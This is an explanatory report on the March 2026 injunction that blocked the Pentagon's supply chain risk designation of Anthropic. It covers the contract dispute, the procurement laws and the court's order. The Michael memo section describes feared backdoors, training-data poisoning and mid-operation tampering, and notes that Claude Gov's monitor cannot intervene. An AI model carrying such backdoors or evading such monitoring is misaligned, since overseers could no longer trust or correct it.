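# The March 2026 Court Order Halting the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Designation of Anthropic

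## What was the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Her order temporarily halted the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, along with a presidential order that every federal agency stop using the company's products and a ban on military contractors doing business with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation on September 25.

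Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a contract term. The Pentagon, which is the US Department of Defense and which the administration and the court papers call the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human oversight. The dispute ended with the Pentagon labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the procurement laws at issue, that term means roughly the risk that someone will sabotage or subvert a sensitive government system through a product supplied for it.

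Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and buy from another company. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Lin considered only whether the government broke the law when it did more than stop doing business with Anthropic. She declined to decide who should set the limits on military AI.

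### Claude Gov and the two restrictions

Seven former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic said its guiding principle is that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. With access to software tools, it can also carry out tasks for a user, sometimes with little supervision. Such models can state falsehoods with confidence, and a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice.

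US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data analytics contractor. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the versions of the model that Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic announced them publicly that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). It limited access to agencies working in classified environments, and said the models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at reading intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data.

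The commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards are much more limited. Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores.

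The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser too. The commercial policy forbids designing weapons and watching people without their consent, among many other things. By January 2026, the Pentagon version permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute was over these two restrictions, which predated the negotiations.

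They were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. This helps explain why the company insisted so firmly on the wording, which was its only safeguard once it handed Claude over. Anthropic's lack of access also became awkward for the government later, when officials argued that the company might tamper with military systems.

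For about a year, no one at the Pentagon seems to have objected to the restrictions. While they were in force, the department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for the highest security levels of cloud computing short of classified work. In July the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement to develop prototypes. The $200 million figure Anthropic announced was the agreement's maximum value, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar deals. In August a further agreement offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

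The government's lawyers later found one complaint from this period. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

Although these approvals did not oblige the Pentagon to accept the same terms in its next contract, they help show whether officials had thought the terms made Anthropic dangerous. In her August order, Lin found that the department had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

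### From the GenAI.mil talks to the deadline

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform through which the Pentagon wants to give its three million military and civilian personnel direct access to leading AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept "all lawful uses" instead. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon then extended the demand to all its present and future uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

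From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email and exchanged drafts of contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the talks as cordial throughout, and Michael did not dispute this in the declarations he gave the court before the March ruling.

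On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), he directed officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The memorandum does not name Anthropic, and its reasoning applies well beyond one supplier. Hegseth saw military AI as a race, and told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning an imperfect fit between what a model does and what people want it to do. Anthropic's position on the two restrictions rested on almost the opposite judgment.

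By then the two sides were also arguing in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, even in democracies, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on February 12. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things."

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth on February 24. Heck's account of the meeting is the only detailed one in the court record, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or compromised. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses."

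Hegseth backed the deadline with two threats. The Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from work with the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. The worries behind them can be reconciled, since the more a military depends on a product, the more it has to fear from a supplier it does not trust. The remedies are harder to reconcile, because the first would remove Claude from military systems and the second would keep it there.

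On February 26, Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. Anthropic insisted that it was not walking away from the negotiations, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Amodei (2026) gave the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that choosing contractors was the department's prerogative and that Anthropic would help with a smooth transition if the department chose someone else.

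### What each side argued

Anthropic objected to using today's AI models in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that they are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In the February 26 statement, he called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracies, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might become critical as well. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for fully autonomous targeting. It had offered to do joint research on reliability, but according to Amodei the Pentagon had not accepted. As Claude's maker, Anthropic can speak with some authority about its present limits, and better models could in time remove the objection.

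The technical worry about mass surveillance was that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and so break civil liberties law by accident. The political worry was that the law was out of date. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but AI can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people, which Congress did not anticipate when it wrote the current rules.

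Anthropic's position was most open to criticism on political grounds. Amodei was refusing some uses precisely because they might be legal and he thought the law should be stricter. This was the Pentagon's main objection. It held that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and that within those limits the President and the military are responsible for how the country defends itself, whereas a supplier is accountable to neither voters nor commanders. The department declared that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it ran its operations. Hegseth later made the same point about "unelected tech executives."

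The Pentagon also made a practical argument. Michael told the court that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is right, an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for a private company's answer. Michael's account is the most concrete support in the record for the claim about a veto. In her March order, Lin interpreted the remark as being about exceptions to two contract terms, not as a demand for a place in the chain of command. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond those in its usage policy.

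In a March 5 statement for Anthropic, Amodei repeated that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use. That distinction is fair, but it leaves room for dispute because someone still has to decide whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance or a particular weapon has enough human oversight.

The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two restrictions would have had little effect on its day-to-day work, and Anthropic was risking its government business over uses that nobody had announced. The dispute was over who would have the final say if the Pentagon's plans changed.

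### The legal terms

President Trump announced his order on the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline. Hegseth followed with the contractor ban a little over an hour later, and the formal designation came on March 3. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and asked for a preliminary injunction.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that forbids certain conduct until the court has decided the case. Judges treat it as an extraordinary remedy. The party requesting it must clearly show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer harm in the meantime that no later judgment could repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. When the government opposes the injunction, courts treat the last two requirements as one. Lost income often doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a court can order the loser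 to repay it. Here, however, the government did not contest that Anthropic would be unable to recover its losses from the Treasury. In March, 17 days after the company sued, Lin ruled that its claims would probably succeed.

A stay temporarily suspends a court order or a government action. Lin stayed her own injunction for seven days so the government could ask an appeals court to block it.

Several of Anthropic's claims rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside a federal agency's action if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. An action is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A judge may not overturn a reasoned decision merely because she would have made a different one. Anthropic used the Act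 to challenge the designation and the contractor ban. It challenged the President's order under the Constitution and also argued that Congress had never given him the power to issue it.

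## What did the government do to Anthropic, and under which laws?

Anthropic challenged three measures in San Francisco. Two of them, the order to federal agencies and the contractor ban, began as social media posts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in March that neither post cited any statute. The third, the formal designation, rested on a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. On the same day, the Pentagon made a parallel designation under another law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court.

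### The Presidential Directive

Trump posted his order, which the court papers call the Presidential Directive, on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on February 27. He told "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase the products out. He wrote that the government "will not do business with them again" and set no end date. He also warned the company to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences."

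Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon into obeying the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution, and said this endangered troops. He also called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY."

The order applied to federal agencies, not private companies, but it covered agencies that had no part in the dispute. Lin cited the National Endowment for the Arts, which would have been barred from using Claude to design its website.

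Agencies obeyed at once. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its AI platform for other agencies that same Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. The agency that oversees the nuclear weapons stockpile issued stop-work orders the following week. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that the General Services Administration had also terminated Anthropic's "OneGov" contract.

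Trump cited no law for the order, but that does not by itself make it illegal, because a president has general authority over the executive branch. In August, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, although she ruled for the company on other grounds.

### The Hegseth Directive

At 5:14 p.m. Eastern, just after the deadline, Hegseth posted on X that he was ordering the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The court papers call this post the Hegseth Directive. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." He called the decision "final" but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

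The contractor ban covered private companies' business even when it had nothing to do with defense. A firm that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not have kept a military contract. Anthropic complained that Hegseth had not explained who counted as a "partner" or what counted as "commercial activity." Read literally, the ban would have applied to some of Anthropic's own investors. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, lists Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held owners of 10 percent or more of the company's stock. Google had its own AI agreement with the Pentagon.

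Hegseth gave much the same reasons as Trump. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric," and said its real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations. Officials repeated the veto claim in the formal designation. Neither Hegseth nor Trump mentioned sabotage or tampering, the dangers that the supply chain laws address.

### Two letters, two laws and two courts

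On March 4, Anthropic received two letters signed by Hegseth and dated March 3. They notified the company that it was a supply chain risk, one under § 3252 and the other under § 4713.

The Section 3252 designation concerned covered systems, which are national security information systems. Hegseth stated that using Anthropic's products in them presented a supply chain risk, that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The designation took effect immediately and had no end date, though Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon. The government later said the legal effect was to keep Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor.

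The Section 4713 designation was broader. Hegseth wrote that he was taking "all" the exclusion measures the statute allows, in "all" covered procurements, against "all" of Anthropic's products and services. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in an April 8 order that, as a result, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, started to remove Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*.

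Even so, both letters were narrower than the posts. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in its guidance for contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), that the letters covered every Anthropic affiliate but only Pentagon procurements. Neither letter legally supported a ban on purely commercial dealings or an order that the Treasury or the State Department stop using Claude.

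Anthropic had to sue twice because the two laws have different rules on judicial review. Section 3252 names no special court, so a company can sue in a federal district court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. For Section 4713, Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction, and companies have 60 days to file a petition there. Anthropic filed its petition the same day as the San Francisco suit. Even a complete victory in San Francisco would leave the Section 4713 designation in force.

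### How the two laws compare

In 2011, Congress enacted the law that became § 3252. A 2010 Senate report expressed concern that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. In its 2012 instructions for using the power, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements."

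The U.S. Congress added § 4713 in *Public Law 115–390* (2018), as part of a wider supply chain security act. Anthropic said Congress was responding to the examples of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The power under § 4713 was due to expire after five years, but the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, extends it to the end of 2033.

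The table compares that text with § 3252, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The feared act | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data or otherwise manipulating it |
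| Technology covered | National security systems and information technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including all cloud computing, telecommunications and products with embedded software |
| Who may use the power | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Advice required first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers that finds a "significant" risk |
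| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, plus a statement of which procurements the decision covers |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice of the recommendation and, where security permits, its basis, with 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | No special procedure | The agency head may act first and give notice as soon as practicable afterward |
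| Notice to Congress | Required, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | Required, with a discussion of less intrusive measures |
| Court review | No special court, but no review if the Secretary uses his power to withhold the reasons | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Much of the later argument was about the first row. Under § 3252, the government must show a risk from an adversary. Section 4713 does not use the word "adversary", although Anthropic argued that the section's list of hostile acts describes covert attacks by enemies of the United States. The Russian and Chinese examples support Anthropic's account of what worried Congress. But Congress did not limit § 4713 to foreign companies, and it barred agencies from excluding a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned.

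Section 4713 also covers more technology than § 3252. An AI assistant on an ordinary Pentagon office network, for example, might fall outside § 3252, because the network is not a national security system, but still fall within § 4713. But § 4713 also gives the company more protection. The agency must normally warn the company and let it respond before deciding, and must review its decision every year. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no advance notice under either law. For the § 4713 designation, it relied on the exception for urgent cases.

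According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk. Anthropic knew of no earlier public use of § 4713 and only one use of the wider 2018 act, against a Swiss company that the Russian government had praised.

That act also allows a government-wide ban. An interagency council can recommend excluding a supplier from federal procurement, and the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence may then order this for their parts of the government. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to respond. Trump's post had much the same effect in an afternoon, without this process. Anthropic feared that the Section 4713 designation would start the process.

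### Ordinary debarment

The government rarely needs a supply chain law to stop working with a contractor. An agency can terminate a contract for its own convenience, or for cause if the contractor breaches it. It can also decline to award new work to a company it does not consider "responsible," a judgment that can take into account the company's integrity and business ethics.

Agencies usually exclude a company from federal contracting for a longer period by debarring it, and may suspend it in the meantime. Procurement regulations list the permitted causes. In most circumstances the contractor gets notice of the proposed action and can oppose it through a formal process. Agencies may debar a company to protect the government's interests but not to punish it.

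Both supply chain laws let the government avoid that process, though § 4713 normally requires its own notice and gives the company 30 days to reply. Under § 3252, a company may learn of its exclusion only after the fact. Lin suggested that Congress left out the usual protections because it expected most targets to be foreign actors with no right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A slow public hearing would also work poorly against an actual saboteur. The case for skipping the hearing is weaker when the target is a domestic company in an open contract dispute.

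### The Michael memo

Hegseth signed the Section 3252 designation on the joint recommendation of the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer. They wrote that Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert its product because the company kept "the ability and necessity to continuously update" it. They attached a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, gave the detailed reasoning. The memo is dated March 2, three days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

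Michael began by arguing that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors." A black box is a system whose inner workings the user cannot inspect, and a backdoor is a concealed way to get into a system or change how it behaves. He wrote that someone at Anthropic with privileged access and bad intentions could "subtly poison the training data," which means planting examples that teach the model unwanted behavior. He also worried that the model might "drift," or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might try to disable or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations."

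Some of these concerns are reasonable. Nobody can fully predict what a large language model will do by inspecting it, and the people who train it have many chances to influence its behavior. But this is true of every company's models, and Lin noted that the officials had not explained why Anthropic's updates were riskier than other suppliers'.

Michael's memo distinguished Anthropic by its conduct. He wrote that the risk had grown during the contract talks from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an "unacceptable national security threat." He said it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires, and again when the company asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He also wrote that Anthropic used the final weeks of talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly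 hostile manner through the press," and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although their existing contract allowed that use.

Michael later told the court that the last complaint stemmed from a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. He identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of its tools.

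The memo argued, in effect, that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. If the Pentagon cannot see inside a model, it has to rely on the maker's good faith, and Michael thought Anthropic had shown it would put its own views above its customer's. In the later litigation, the government's lawyers extended this argument, saying the company could secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. That is a more serious worry than a remote shutdown because Anthropic would not need access to Claude once the Pentagon was using it. The argument about trust also made Anthropic's criticism in the press part of the evidence against the company, which became a constitutional problem for the government.

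### The removal order and the government's concessions

In a March 5 memorandum (Anthropic dates it March 6), the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days. They also had to take the products off the lists and marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology, and add the restriction to "all current and future contracts" with defense companies. The instruction to remove the products from all systems went well beyond § 3252, which concerns only national security systems, but the Pentagon could have removed Claude from its own computers without any designation.

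Defense companies still had to work out what they could do with Claude. At the hearing on March 24, Lin asked Eric Hamilton, a Justice Department lawyer, about Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. According to Lin's order, Hamilton agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all," though Law & Crime quoted his answer as "basically correct." The Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ label is ‘punishing’ Anthropic* reports that he acknowledged § 3252 "does not go as far" as Hegseth's statement, and said he knew of no authority that would let the Pentagon categorically bar contractors from using a company's products in their other work. When Lin asked why Hegseth had made a statement with no legal effect, Hamilton said he didn't know.

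Hamilton said that any legal obligation on contractors came through the formal designation, and that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for separate commercial dealings with Anthropic. He agreed that, under the Section 3252 designation, a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system if it did so under a general license. That fits the Pentagon's regulations, which exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract.

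Two weeks earlier, Mayer Brown had told contractors that they could keep their commercial relationships with Anthropic and use its products outside their defense work. But many Pentagon contracts require the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk," and the firm warned that the Pentagon might treat continued use of Claude on such a contract as a breach.

That caution made sense, because Hamilton's answer about Claude Code did not settle what § 4713 prohibited. In a March 19 filing in the Washington case, which Anthropic quoted in its brief, the government said that contractors "may not use" the company's products "while working on Department contracts." A programmer on a Pentagon project might therefore have been allowed to use Claude Code under one designation but not under the other.

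In its court filings, the administration also retreated from a broad government-wide ban, Newsday reported, but by then more than a dozen departments and agencies had acted on Trump's post. Hamilton conceded that Hegseth's contractor ban had no legal force, but the government would not agree to a court order against it. He told Lin that the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation" and would act as needed to reduce the risk from Anthropic.

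## What did the injunction forbid, and what did it leave alone?

On March 26, Lin issued a 43-page opinion explaining her ruling and a separate three-page order. The order barred officials from acting on the two social media posts and the Section 3252 designation. It did not require any agency to buy Claude, and it left the Section 4713 designation in force.

### From the complaint to the ruling

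When Anthropic sued on March 9, it first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant within days. Lin held a video conference the next day and decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This took longer but gave the government time to respond and Lin a fuller record. She gave the government until March 17 to file its opposition and Anthropic until March 20 to reply.

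Anthropic first saw the detailed reasons for the designation when the government disclosed the Michael memo in its opposition. Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation on February 27, and the formal letters had reached Anthropic on March 4. Anthropic filed two new declarations with its reply, including one from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, who said the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works. Lin gave the government until the morning of March 24 to answer, and Michael submitted a further declaration.

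She heard both sides that afternoon. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* reports that she appeared to lean heavily toward Anthropic and said her first impression was that the government was punishing the company for disagreeing in public. The government's lawyers answered that Anthropic had made itself untrustworthy by trying to restrict how the military used its models.

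Lin still needed to know which agencies used Claude. She let Anthropic file evidence on that immediately after the hearing and gave the government 24 hours to object. She ruled the next day, March 26.

### The bar on 17 agencies

The first part of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) dealt with the Presidential Directive. It bound 17 agencies and their heads:

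- the Pentagon and the Departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Veterans Affairs
- the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Social Security Administration and NASA
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Endowment for the Arts

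These agencies could not enforce the directive or anything they had already done in response to it. They could not issue or maintain instructions for carrying it out, or take any other action to further its purposes. The word "maintain" mattered because many agencies had acted within hours of Trump's post. An agency that had told its staff to stop using Claude could not leave that instruction in place.

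Lin included agencies that Anthropic had shown either used Claude, directly or through another company, or had said they would stop using it. She also included agencies that gave others access to Claude, such as the General Services Administration. The order covered fewer agencies than Trump's post, which had addressed every federal agency. It left out the Justice Department, for example.

Lin also did not order Trump to withdraw the post. Trump was not a defendant, and the injunction instead barred the agencies from carrying out his instruction.

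Anthropic had also asked Lin to bind the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff. Its lawyer cited the office's "likely role in carrying out" the directive. Lin refused "at this time" because nothing in the record showed that the office had acted on it, but she said the office still could not work with an enjoined agency, or act on that agency's authority, to get around the order. The result was cautious, since Anthropic had evidence of what the 17 agencies were doing but only a prediction about the White House.

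The government objected that some of the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally hears cases over canceled federal contracts and can award money. Lin answered that Anthropic was challenging policies under the Constitution and was not asking her to undo particular contract terminations. Her order therefore stopped agencies from relying on the directive but did not award Anthropic payment for lost contracts.

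### The further bar on the Pentagon and Hegseth

The second part of the order applied only to the Pentagon, Hegseth, and anyone acting for or in concert with them. It barred them from enforcing the Section 3252 designation or the Hegseth Directive, including the directive's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. As with the Presidential Directive, they also could not keep in place any guidance implementing either measure or further its purposes in another way.

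Lin then used 5 U.S.C. § 705, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, to suspend the effective date of the Hegseth Directive and the designation. Section 705 allows a court to postpone an agency's action while it reviews whether the action is legal. Such a stay suspends the action itself, whereas an injunction prohibits particular people from taking certain actions. The designation had already taken effect on March 3, so the stay removed its legal force until the court decided the case. Lin did not apply § 705 to the Presidential Directive.

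The government had until April 6 to file a report describing what it had done to comply and certifying that it had complied.

Anthropic had to post a $100 bond by the same date. Courts can require a bond from the party that wins a preliminary injunction, to compensate the other side if the injunction later proves to have been a mistake. The government wanted one because, it said, the order might force it to spend money on "unneeded and unwanted uses" of Claude. Lin set a nominal amount because the order did not require the government to buy anything and it had not shown any other cost.

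The judge delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court for an emergency stay. Anthropic did not oppose the delay.

### What "restores the status quo" meant

Lin wrote that the order "restores the status quo," meaning the legal position on February 27 just before Trump's post. The government could still take "any lawful action that would have been available to it" at that point. It could end a contract through the usual procedures, decline to sign a new one, or insist on "all lawful uses" as a condition of future work. But it could not rely on the two posts or the Section 3252 designation.

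The government's main argument about harm was that "a hostile and untrustworthy corporate owner" might sabotage an AI model in a national security system. Lin replied that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude in any such system, so officials who were worried about sabotage could remove it.

That freedom also limited Anthropic's win. Mayrell (2026) explained to business clients of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, that the order did not force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's preferred contract limits. Agencies could still set technical requirements and reject products that did not meet them.

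It could be hard to tell whether an agency had violated the order, because the answer often depended on an official's reasons. The Treasury could replace Claude to save money but not because the President had told it to, and those decisions might look identical from the outside. Lin required any switch to be "consistent with applicable regulations, statutes, and constitutional provisions," so Anthropic could argue that an agency had given a false reason. But the order set no test for whether a stated reason was false, and Anthropic would have needed evidence of the agency's motives.

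The order also did not address whether the Pentagon could issue a new designation under § 3252. The Secretary had that power on February 27, so the status quo clause suggests that he could use it again if he had proper grounds and followed the required steps. But a quick second attempt on the same record would have risked violating the order, which barred the Pentagon from furthering the purposes of the first designation.

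### Four cases

The National Endowment for the Arts was one of the 17 agencies covered by the injunction, which barred it from rejecting Claude for its website because of Trump's post. The agency could still hire Anthropic for the work or choose another company whose price or product it preferred. The Section 4713 designation did not affect that choice because it covered only Pentagon procurements.

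If a military contractor used Claude in a customer service chatbot for its ordinary commercial customers, the injunction barred the Pentagon from dropping the contractor for dealing with Anthropic.

Government lawyers had already said that the Pentagon did not intend to do so. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* called this a "critical concession." But the government had refused to let Lin make it binding, and she concluded that the threat of harm was still immediate enough to justify an injunction. Her order replaced a stated intention, which officials could have changed, with a duty that a court could enforce.

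The injunction did not require the contractor to keep using Claude, so a company worried about its relationship with the Pentagon could still choose to switch to another model. The answer would change if the contractor ran the chatbot for the Pentagon, for instance to answer recruits' questions under a military contract, because the government maintained that the Section 4713 designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

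Suppose a company wants to sell the Pentagon a national security system with Claude built in, such as one for intelligence analysis. The injunction barred the Pentagon from using the Section 3252 designation to keep Claude out of that system.

In practice, the contractor still could not offer Claude, because the Section 4713 designation excluded it and Lin had no power to review that designation. On April 8, six days after her injunction took effect, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the wider government ban was still blocked in California.

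A win in both courts would have allowed the contractor to make its offer, but the Pentagon could still have chosen a competing system.

The injunction protected Anthropic from being shut out by unlawful means, but it expressly allowed the Pentagon to switch to a rival model from Google, OpenAI or another supplier, as long as it followed the ordinary rules. Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" was a legitimate reason to switch, as the company agreed.

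### How the order took effect

Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" on X that night and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Lin had delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek an emergency stay, but it never did. It filed a notice of appeal on Thursday, April 2, which does not by itself suspend an injunction. The delay expired that day, as the law firm Jones Walker noted, and the order took effect.

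The government may have seen little urgency. The injunction already allowed it to replace Claude, and the Section 4713 designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon procurements.

The Pentagon sent its senior leaders a memorandum about the injunction on April 2, and other agencies circulated copies of the order to their staff. In its April 6 compliance report, the government said that it had withdrawn its earlier guidance and restored access to Anthropic's products, according to Mayrell. It also said that the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers," as quoted in MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). Lin's order barred the Pentagon from enforcing the Section 3252 designation but allowed it to go ahead with its plans to replace Claude.

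### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews Lin's decisions. The court initially gave the Justice Department until April 30 to explain why the injunction was wrong, according to 1News' *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026). On April 22, the government asked the court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided the challenge to the Section 4713 designation.

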